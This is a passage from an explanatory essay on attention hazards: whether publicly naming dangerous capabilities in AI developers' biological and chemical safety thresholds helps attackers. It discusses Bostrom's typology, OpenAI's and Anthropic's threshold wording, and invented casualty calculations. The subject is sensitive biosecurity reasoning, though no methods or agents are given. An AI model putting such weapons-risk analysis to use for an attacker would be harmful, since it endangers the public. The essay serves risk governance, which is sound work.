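# Attention hazards from naming dangerous capabilities in AI safety thresholds

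## What attention hazards are and what AI thresholds say in public

An attention hazard is the added risk that comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known. It is one kind of information hazard, which is a risk from spreading true information. The concept has become relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents describing the abilities they consider most dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They do this so that outsiders can hold them to the precautions they have promised, but anyone who wants such a weapon can also read the documents.

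The documents publicly identify particular capabilities as dangerous without explaining how to obtain them. The dispute is over whether this alone can help an attacker who could have found every relevant fact in a library.

### Bostrom's typology

The term "attention hazard" comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and he sorted these hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. He also described template hazards, where people copy a bad example; signalling hazards, where an act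 reveals something about the person who performs it; and evocation hazards, where a vivid account provokes a state of mind that a dry one would not.

A school exam shows how data, idea and attention hazards differ. A leaked answer key is a data hazard, because a pupil who has it needs nothing else. A remark that the examiner reuses old papers is an idea hazard, because it contains no answers but a pupil who hears it can look for the papers. An attention hazard arises if every pupil owns the same forty-chapter textbook and the teacher says within earshot of the class that she is worried about chapter seventeen. She reveals nothing about the chapter's contents, but the pupils now know which chapter to read.

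Bostrom argued that pointing out a few especially potent ways of doing harm helps an adversary because it shortens the "vast search task" of finding the most effective one among countless options. He inferred that the better defenders become at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an opponent. He also classified hazards by their effect, and under that scheme this harm is an "enemy hazard", information that makes an adversary stronger. He said he did not try to establish how common or serious any of these harms are, so his paper is useful for definitions but is weak evidence that attackers really behave this way.

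Bostrom's term "signalling hazard" is easy to confuse with an attention hazard, because a company that issues a warning can be said to "signal" to attackers where they should look, and Bostrom himself uses the verb that way when he describes attention hazards. His signalling hazard concerns a hidden quality of the sender. In his example, a serious academic avoids a subject that attracts crackpots because working on it would make him look like one. The worry about naming dangerous capabilities is about what readers learn about weapons, although a company that announces such a capability in its own model also reveals something about itself, which one could reasonably class as signalling.

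### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe what an AI system might help someone do, or might do by itself, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Once OpenAI judges that a model has reached the level it calls High, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the level it calls Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, and it undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

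A developer can in one sense set a threshold without naming a dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, compares four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training. An attacker who reads it learns nothing about weapons, but other readers learn little too, because processing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. A risk threshold states how likely or how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. This is the most direct measure, but the Forum considers it difficult to apply reliably. An outcome-based threshold describes a scenario in which somebody misuses the model, which again requires naming a danger. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind for biological risks because developers can test for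 a capability more easily than they can calculate a risk.

Developers must write down what a capability is before they can test for it. OpenAI, for example, formally tracks an area of risk only if it can identify a causal pathway from the AI system to severe harm and can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies then in print. Lawmakers have added pressure to publish, and the report sets out the relevant legal texts. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to post conspicuously on their websites how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose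 AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. Neither passage specifies in how much detail a company must describe a capability, but a company under either regime can hardly avoid discussing dangerous capabilities altogether.

### The wording now in force

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to suitable equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological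 threat without human intervention.

These levels date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a restricted model for biology and drug development, on 30 October, it still classified the model as High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

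Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines them. CB-1 applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Footnotes specify weapons whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

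Until 26 May 2026, CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of companies' terms, notes that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

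That description is hard to accept in full. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, and also that the models do not meet the new threshold. (Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's performance on a task compared with using other resources.) Anthropic would have had trouble making both claims under the old wording.

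Anthropic's revision raised the threshold and, as a side effect, revealed more to the public. The new text identifies scarce expertise as the main obstacle and lists the broad stages of work for which a team would otherwise need a specialist.

The companies' thresholds differ less than their wording suggests. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the policies of six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that all six used slight variations of one core threshold. That threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources open to them. Several firms also had thresholds for skilled actors or novel weapons, but the firms had not converged on these.

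Every firm in the comparison relied on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum conceded that each developer has to judge for itself what the word requires. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a reader cannot tell whether the High level means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI could answer that complaint by publishing a percentage, which would give an attacker no hint about what to attempt. Attention hazards depend instead on how narrowly a company describes the kind of help that worries it.

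Developers measure a model by what it adds to the resources people already have. Microsoft, in the passage that METR quotes, rates a model Low if it only repeats public information. One can apply the same test to the developers' own documents. Much of the disagreement over naming dangerous capabilities is about how much a sentence in a safety policy adds to what an attacker could easily find without it.

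### A ladder of specificity

It helps to separate four depths at which a public statement about a dangerous capability can stop.

| Depth | What a reader learns | Where the material is |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons class | Which broad family of weapons worries the writer | Headings of the published policies |
| Type of capability | What kind of help would cause alarm, and for whom | The thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic |
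| Particular step or agent | Which obstacle in the work, or which organism or substance, matters most | Largely outside the published thresholds |
| Test item | The question or task that evaluators put to a model | With evaluators; the public mostly sees scores |

The published thresholds name types of capability, though some come close to being more specific than that. The Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities for evaluators to test, ranging from generating ideas to acquiring materials to autonomous research, but any weapons project would pass through these stages, and the list doesn't single out any agent. OpenAI goes slightly further at its Critical level, where it measures severity against a category of dangerous agents drawn up by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it doesn't single out any agent in that category.

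Developers do more detailed work for smaller audiences. For novel weapons, Anthropic commits to identifying the most concerning specific pathways and sharing them with policymakers. OpenAI has a separate research category for nuclear and radiological risks, where it plans to consult the US government because some of the relevant information is classified.

Published test results typically include a model's score but very little about the questions. For example, Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI prepared with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, when refusals are counted as correct answers. The indicative mark for High capability was 80%. Some less sensitive material is openly available, such as certain benchmarks of general laboratory skill.

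The developers quoted here all use the phrase "biological weapons", so in practice the dispute is over whether to name particular steps or agents. A threshold tied to one concrete bottleneck is easier to test than one about weapons development as a whole, which no company can ethically test from end to end. It also leaves a company less room to argue that its model hasn't reached the threshold. But an attacker would learn from it which bottleneck experts consider decisive.

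Bostrom's own example, however, belongs at the top of the ladder. He suggested that if public discussion concentrates on defence against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it prioritises biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe. On Bostrom's reasoning, an attacker could use that ranking even though it mentions no capability. So no level of the ladder is safe by definition, and the risk at each level depends on what attackers already know and how they choose.

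People who think about this problem tend to hold one of three views. The first is that naming a dangerous capability directs attackers to it, so they don't have to search among many possible paths. The second is that these capabilities are already so well known, notably from published lists of dangerous research, that naming them tells attackers nothing new. The third is that visible secrecy, such as a blacked-out passage in a developer's safety report, reveals more than naming the capability would.

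## The view that naming a dangerous capability directs attackers to it

People who hold this view accept that the relevant facts are already published, but point out that a dangerous person still has to think of an option, prefer it to the alternatives, believe it will work and want to be the one who tries it. A public warning could help that person at each of these points even if it contains no technical details.

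Bostrom thought that discussing an idea can be harmful even after it is public, because each discussion makes the idea more salient. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) applied the same thought in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, their practical advice for people taking an introductory course on preventing biological catastrophes. They warned against "amplifying the signal of public but relatively obscure information".

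### Four ways in which a name could help

An attacker may never have thought of the option. Driving a lorry into a crowd needs no special training, yet lorries were common for most of a century before it became a familiar form of terrorism, perhaps because few people inclined to such violence had considered it. The example supports the view less than it seems to, because the method probably spread through the sight of other attacks rather than through anyone's warning. The groups behind the later attacks may also have differed from earlier ones in what they thought was worth doing.

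*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist Kevin Esvelt, discusses a laboratory that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its methods. Esvelt wrote that the possibility of assembling such a virus was hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology. He thought most other people were unlikely to connect earlier, harmless work in the field with dangerous viruses until news articles spelled out the connection.

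Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that delaying the spread of a dangerous idea can be very valuable, even if somebody else would have thought of it eventually. They note that Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace, and that the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, on first hearing the idea, thought it stupid not to have seen it. They also offer a calculation, which they admit is contrived. Suppose one novel weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. Publicising it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20.

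They estimate the harm at 2.5 percentage points of total risk, which seems to be a slip. Their 5% is a share of the risk, so the total would rise by one fortieth, for example from 10% to 10.25%. That would still be a large increase for a careless conversation to cause. But the calculation concerns a design that nobody has yet publicised. Because the dispute over naming involves ideas already in print, keeping quiet would probably produce a shorter delay.

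Other attackers know of many options but can't tell which is best, and a warning saves them effort. Someone who examined 100 options in random order would look at about 50 on average before reaching the best one, but with a reliable shortlist of five would look at only about three. This is Bostrom's search argument. It assumes a patient, methodical attacker, almost the opposite of one to whom the option had never occurred. The effort saved also depends on how much the warning narrows the search. The published AI thresholds mostly name types of capability, such as helping novices to create known biological threats, which leaves nearly all of the search to do. Naming a particular step or agent would remove much more of it.

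An expert's fear of a capability also makes it more credible as an option. A company's belief in a particular danger carries more weight than a remark on an internet forum if the company has delayed a product or paid for extra safeguards because of it, since acting on the belief cost money. Bostrom observed that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of its potential. This may matter most inside organisations, where someone with an idea has to persuade whoever controls the money. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan to use several aircraft at once for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity.

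Warnings can also make a weapon seem easier to build than it is. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many headlines about AI give the impression that sophisticated biological weapons are now within reach of any malicious person. An attacker who believed those headlines would overestimate his chances. Bostrom limited his definition of information hazards to true information, so an exaggerated warning isn't strictly one, but it could still lead people to pursue a weapon, quite possibly one they would fail to build.

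Finally, publicity can make a weapon attractive to someone who already knows about it and understands how hard it is to make. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn that a public outcry over whether scientists should have released a finding publicises the finding, shows bad actors which approaches experts consider especially dangerous, and gives people who seek notoriety a reason to pursue them. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, suggests that extensive coverage of a newly discovered virus might prompt several attempts at bioterrorism at once.

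Righetti also gives reasons to doubt that notoriety attracts attackers: most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, lone attackers typically choose simpler plots, and a bombing or an assassination is a much easier way to get attention. If notoriety does attract attackers, however, this effect is worse than the others in one respect, because it could bring in people who would otherwise not have attacked anyone, whereas a hint about which weapon works best mostly redirects people who were going to attack anyway.

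### Which attackers are short of ideas

How much this matters depends on who the attackers are, as Lewis and colleagues explain. If defenders expect a few highly sophisticated attackers, they can share easily discovered hazards widely, because well-meaning people may benefit and the attackers probably know already or will soon work it out. If defenders expect large numbers of unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an easily rediscovered idea can be risky, because many of those attackers would not think of it on their own.

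A common reassurance is that any competent person would think of a given option anyway. That may be true, and it is comforting if the only people likely to try the option are scientists in a state weapons laboratory, but much less so if thousands of people might try it and most of them are not competent.

One objection to this view is that the people who most need the hint are usually the least able to use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, because the bioterrorist may lack the money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down). They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece of information is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the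 most hazardous. The name of a capability is a fairly easy piece to discover, so by this reasoning it should rank low among information hazards as long as the other pieces stay hard to get.

Naming matters most for people who could carry out an attack but haven't thought of it. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, that group was presumably small for biological weapons, since anyone with the skill to make one would normally know enough biology to have had the idea. Lewis and colleagues advised readers to consider where technology is heading as well as its present state, because information becomes more dangerous when a technique it depends on is about to become much cheaper. An AI system that gave practical help to untrained people would have a similar effect. It would supply the harder parts of an attack, so knowing what to ask for, which is the easy part, would make up more of what an attacker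 still needed.

AI could also make naming a capability less risky. The Frontier Model Forum's list of abilities that developers should test begins with generating ideas. If a model can suggest options to anyone who asks, fewer attackers will lack ideas and a published warning will add less. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The case for worrying about names is strongest if models become good at helping people carry out attacks while developers manage to stop them from suggesting attacks.

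### The concept in machine learning

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, carried the concept into machine learning. Their main concern was faked audio, video, images and text. They divided the hazards of research into three kinds according to what an attacker gets, and matched each kind to the people it helps most:

- A product hazard is software that someone can use directly for harm. It helps people with minimal technical ability, and people whose motive is weak, such as those who deceive others online for fun.
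- A data hazard is detailed information or output, such as the code or training data for harmful software. It helps people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers.
- An attention hazard is research that directs attention to an idea or data in a way that increases risk. It helps people who may not have realised that a new technology could serve their aims.

The 2019 paper's example of an attention hazard is the idea that a criminal could use voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech, to defraud people. Neither the paper's definition nor Bostrom's requires the idea to be public already, though Bostrom's includes known ideas. The dispute over AI thresholds, however, is about ideas already in print. This difference matters when people cite the paper in arguments about thresholds, because it is much easier to show that a new idea helps an attacker than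 that repeating an old one does.

Ovadya and Whittlestone's most useful point is that reducing one of these hazards can increase another. Researchers can limit the attention hazard of voice cloning by taking care over what they tell journalists about its criminal uses. But without some public concern, technology platforms may not prioritize detecting cloned voices, and telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number. Staying silent keeps the idea from some criminals but leaves the tools more effective for those who already have it. AI developers face the same conflict. A company that stopped naming dangerous capabilities might reduce the attention hazard of its policy but weaken the outside pressure to put safeguards on its models.

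The paper also traces the path from a new capability to harm. Naming the capability directly affects only the first step, awareness, and affects the later steps indirectly if at all. At the first step, attackers must know about the capability and believe that it can help them. This includes what Ovadya and Whittlestone call "convincibility", which is whether compelling arguments, perhaps from an authoritative third party, could persuade the people who control resources. Attackers must then find the skills to turn the capability into a working method and fit it into what they already do. They will keep using it only if it benefits them and they can tell that it does.

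A fraudster who tries voice cloning will know within days whether it makes money. Someone considering a biological weapon has no such feedback and few successful predecessors to learn from, so he must rely more on what other people believe about the weapon. If experts' fears influence attackers at all, the influence should therefore be stronger in biology than in fraud. This is an inference from the argument, and Ovadya and Whittlestone did not test it.

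They also rejected a simple choice between publishing and withholding. Their list of things that researchers can release to a greater or lesser extent includes "harmful use case ideas", at varying levels of detail. This treats naming a danger as a matter of degree, much as the four depths of specificity do for AI thresholds.

### An invented example with displaced attackers

Even if naming a capability does direct attackers to it, the effect depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are determined to kill others, and that 50 of them would choose a particular route to a weapon if nobody mentioned it, but 150 choose it after someone publicly names it as dangerous. The additional 100 people would otherwise have used methods that cause an average of 0.5 deaths per attempt, or 50 deaths in all. Righetti cites data in which only about 25%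 of terrorist attacks in Europe, and 11% in the United States, cause any deaths, so such a low average is plausible.

Suppose also that the named route kills 10,000 people if it succeeds and nobody if it fails. The effect of naming it then depends on how often it succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths from the 100 extra attempts | Deaths avoided elsewhere | Net effect of naming |
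|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 more deaths |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 50 | No change |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 40 fewer deaths |

If naming a capability diverts *n* people to a route that succeeds with probability *p* and kills *K* people when it does, and the methods they abandon would have killed an average of *d* people per attempt, then expected deaths change by *n*(*pK* − *d*). Naming does harm when *pK* is greater than *d*. The number of people diverted changes the size of the effect but not whether it is harmful, so a warning that diverts thousands of attackers still saves lives if the new route is hopeless.

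For the harms that AI thresholds cover, it would be reckless to name weapons that hardly ever work in the hope of wasting attackers' time, because the break-even success rate, *d* divided by *K*, falls as the weapon becomes more destructive. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people. With that figure in place of 10,000, and everything else unchanged, naming does harm if more than one attempt in 5 million succeeds, a rate too low for any experiment or historical record to distinguish from zero.

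The example assumes that everyone the warning reaches was going to attack anyway. If it also attracts new people who want notoriety, nothing offsets the deaths they cause, so naming becomes harmful at a lower success rate. The example also ignores that attackers who fail may go back to a simpler method, which would reduce the lives saved by diversion. On the other hand, the 100 people who needed the hint are probably less skilled than the 50 who chose the route unprompted, so their success rate should be lower than that of earlier attempts.

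AI may change the success rate. Righetti estimated what would happen if AI systems could coach people through laboratory work and planning an attack. In his model, about 1% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree could currently make a virus in a laboratory, and this coaching would raise the share to about 11%. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The ranges are very wide, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher death toll. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and estimated a somewhat smaller rise in the yearly chance, from 0.1% to 0.6%. All of these figures are informed judgements, and the increases assume a level of AI assistance that Righetti treated as hypothetical.

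Even so, if the success rate in the invented example rose by the same elevenfold increase, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000, the 100 extra attempts would cause 110 expected deaths instead of 10. Naming the route would then add a net 60 deaths instead of preventing 40, even with the wording of the warning unchanged. A company therefore can't settle permanently whether a phrase in its safety policy is harmless, because the answer depends on what AI systems can do at the time.

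Some evidence suggests that the barrier of expertise is already falling. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can enable people with limited training in bioscience to perform at or above expert level. The tasks were done on a computer, so the study can't show that the same people would succeed in a laboratory, where much of the tacit knowledge matters. The paper nevertheless classed its finding as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. An attacker might be attracted by learning that a widely available tool could make up for his lack of training, whichever weapon he had in mind. The paper justified publication by arguing that concealing the finding would impede governance and access controls, and it gave only aggregated results.

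When a developer announces that its model has reached a capability threshold, readers similarly learn that a type of attack has become easier, and they learn it from the organisation best placed to know. On this view, the announcement is therefore more hazardous than the threshold itself, which describes a level of danger that perhaps no model has reached yet.

### What the argument assumes about attackers

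The argument holds only if attackers come across these warnings. Few are likely to read a company's safety policy, so a warning would probably reach most of them through the press, as happened in Esvelt's account of horsepox. Esvelt also argued that each new citation of a public hazard may seem nearly harmless but contributes to a "tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous details become readily accessible to everyone. He left citations out of his own paragraph on the subject for this reason. If he is right, assessing each policy's warning separately will understate the total effect when six companies publish nearly the same threshold and journalists report on all of them. But it also follows that a company would achieve very little if it alone left the warning out.

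The attackers must also be able to act on what they learn. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that this is difficult. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Aum had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its nerve-gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people. Aum clearly had enough ideas and money, and its main difficulty was making and using weapons that worked. Knowing that experts feared a particular route would not have solved that problem, although skilled help might have.

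Lastly, the argument holds only if attackers are short of ideas, or at least unsure which of their ideas is best. Righetti reports that many sources describe terrorists as not very strategic, which could strengthen or weaken the argument. People who don't plan carefully may well overlook good options, so they could learn something new from a warning. But people who choose weapons out of habit, imitation or ideology may also ignore good information about which weapon would kill the most people.

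People who take attention hazards seriously still accept that some dangerous capabilities can be named. Bakerlee and Alexanian list topics that seem generally safe to discuss, including the agents that states developed as weapons in the twentieth century and the current ability of language models to provide information about classic biological weapons. They judged the published tests of AI models that they knew of in March 2024 to be fairly responsible, because those tests concerned whether models lower barriers to known forms of misuse. They were more worried about information on models' ability to generate ideas for novel weapons. By that standard, a threshold for helping novices with known threats is close to harmless, while one for novel weapons needs more care over how specific it is. They treat the classic cases as safe because attackers can be expected to know of them already, and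 people who see little danger in naming capabilities apply that reason much more widely.

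## The view that these capabilities are already well known

People who see little danger in naming capabilities argue that anyone who could use the information already has it. Governments and scientific bodies have published categories of dangerous biological research for more than 20 years, mostly so that laboratories know what to avoid. A company that writes about its worry that AI could help novices make biological weapons is repeating a concern that an attacker could have found in a newspaper, and reading it again does not help him make a weapon.

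### What anyone can already read

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Biologists usually call it the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It lists seven "experiments of concern" that the committee wanted experts to review before anyone carried them out or published them in full. Each entry describes a broad kind of result that would make a disease more harmful or harder to counter.

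Similar categories later formed the basis of US policies on dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. The 2024 version listed nine kinds of result for pathogens and toxins in general, and four more for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In July 2026, US officials replaced it with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for the research they consider most dangerous. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) observed that most of the new policy's seven categories had already appeared in the Fink report.

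Officials could hardly keep these categories secret, because researchers have to apply them. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must check all their current and planned life-sciences research for the risks the policy covers, and must train their researchers every year. These checks and training sessions will regularly remind many biologists which results the government fears most.

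Critics of the policy have raised concerns other than the risk of giving ideas to terrorists. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would impede work on infectious disease. This is weak evidence, since a society of microbiologists would naturally think of its members' work first.

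The US government also publishes its select agent list, which names pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to hold. The published AI thresholds do not name individual agents, so an attacker can already learn more about which agents are dangerous from the government's list than from any of the companies' thresholds.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), published in an open-access journal, gives examples of how an AI model might help produce each kind of result listed in the government's 2024 policy. Most of the examples concern models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, and some concern AI systems that assist with laboratory work. The paper also distinguishes what researchers had already achieved from what they were still developing, which a company's threshold does not show.

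Pannu and colleagues described the capabilities they listed as "generic" and did not publish tests for them. They noted, without objecting, that some companies keep the content of their biological evaluations private because they regard it as an information hazard. They suggested that policymakers consider building a secure private system for developers to share their tests with one another and with governments. So even people who publish detailed tables of dangerous capabilities can accept secrecy about test items.

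Other public lists have followed. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) proposed using such capabilities to decide which biological AI models need a review before anyone builds them. They also cited two reports with further lists and an expert ranking of the most concerning capabilities. A ranking is the sort of information that worried Bostrom. Since experts have already published one, there seems to be little reason to have the same worry about a company policy that doesn't rank the capabilities it lists.

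The wording of the AI thresholds also has public predecessors. Pannu and colleagues recount that in its October 2023 executive order on AI, the White House expressed particular concern about models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices is close to a paraphrase of this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration still warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Under the 2026 research policy, the White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

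AI developers explain their fears publicly and at length. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) answers sceptics who wonder why a company that makes a general-purpose chatbot is so concerned with biology. It gives two main reasons: an outbreak could spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper equipment and materials have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect the public. It also observes that every safety framework published by a leading AI developer at the time mentioned biological risk. It is hard to see what an attacker would learn from another framework that mentions it.

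### Why capabilities rather than pathogens

Pannu and colleagues wanted evaluators to test what AI models can do rather than how they handle a list of particular pathogens. Regulators have often relied on such lists because a clear line makes a rule easy to follow. But modern biotechnology can move parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous result need not involve a listed pathogen. A list also goes out of date, and people who rely on it may stop looking for dangers that aren't on it. Pannu and colleagues cited an earlier National Academies report that concluded it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. They still considered lists useful for controlling who can obtain whole organisms, for instance through export controls.

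The US government has since moved in the same direction. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the July 2026 policy as replacing a limited list of regulated pathogens with an approach based on the consequences of research.

None of these arguments is about attention hazards, but a threshold can describe a capability without naming an agent. Regulators and developers who prefer capability-based thresholds for scientific reasons therefore also tell attackers less about which organism to choose.

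A pathogen list mostly records dangers that people have recognised for decades, whereas a list of AI capabilities has to cover future dangers too. Most of the examples in Pannu and colleagues' table were not yet established when they published it. The claim that everything is already well known therefore holds much better for the categories of harm, which go back to at least 2004, than for the ways AI might cause them, which appeared beside those categories only in 2025. Bakerlee and Alexanian made much the same distinction between known and novel forms of misuse.

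### Who could use a threshold sentence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more careful way to ask whether publishing something helps an attacker. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the model was futile, which is the simplest form of the "they will get it anyway" argument.

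Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, where an attacker would have had the knowledge even if nobody had published it, perhaps by working it out himself or hearing it from other attackers. They then consider whether he can absorb and apply what he reads. That depends on whether he comes across it and understands it, how much of what he needs it contains, and whether he can use advice meant for defenders to improve his attack.

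The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge in it but not capable enough to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone", and its size depends on what the publication contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes even very skilled people, because almost everyone who can use the finding needed somebody else to publish it. The zone extends to people with hardly any skill if the publication is software that breaks into computers at the press of a button.

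The framework was meant for research, but it can also apply to a sentence such as OpenAI's High threshold for helping novices. Counterfactual possession is very likely here, since attackers could easily think of the idea themselves. Libraries have books on biological weapons, millions of people use chatbots, and connecting the two takes no special training. An attacker will understand the sentence at once, unlike most research papers, but can apply almost nothing in it because it doesn't name an agent, describe a method, or give a way around a safeguard.

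Let *f* be the level of skill at which a person would find an idea without help, and *u* the level needed to use it. Publication helps people whose skill lies between *u* and *f*. For an original research paper, *f* may be very high, which makes this band wide. For a threshold sentence, *f* is close to zero, while *u* is high because making a weapon is hard. The band is then empty, since everyone skilled enough to use the idea has already had it.

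AI systems that coach people through laboratory work would lower *u*, but on this reasoning naming would help no one unless *u* fell below *f*, so that making a weapon took less ability than thinking of one. The argument is much harder to make about detailed methods, which were at issue in the dispute over experiments on H5N1 bird flu, because *f* is far higher for them.

Shevlane and Dafoe put two limits on this kind of reasoning, and both make it harder for a company to rely on it. They argue that researchers should ignore both the possibility that somebody else will publish the same thing and the claim that a publication adds little to the existing literature. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each author can treat everyone else's publications as fixed and conclude that their own are harmless. Esvelt makes much the same complaint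 about citations.

For threshold sentences, whether the argument from prior publication holds depends on who counts as part of the field. If the field consists only of AI developers, the argument holds, because the Fink report, the government's research policy and Pannu and colleagues' table would still be in print even if every developer deleted biology from its safety policy. If the field also includes governments and scientific bodies, a general rule of silence would reduce what attackers can read in future, but laboratories would then have to comply with research rules that nobody was allowed to write down.

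The other limit is that the view must hold for everyone who might misuse the knowledge, not just the most capable. It is easy to say that a state weapons laboratory learns nothing from OpenAI's thresholds, but the same must be true of a graduate student with a grudge.

The view also weakens the argument for publication as a warning. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when a technology has a single obvious misuse, warning people about it is redundant because defenders already know. A name too familiar to help attackers is probably also too familiar to alert anyone else. A company that holds this view therefore needs another reason to publish its threshold, such as promising safeguards that outsiders can check.

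### Published is not the same as noticed and believed

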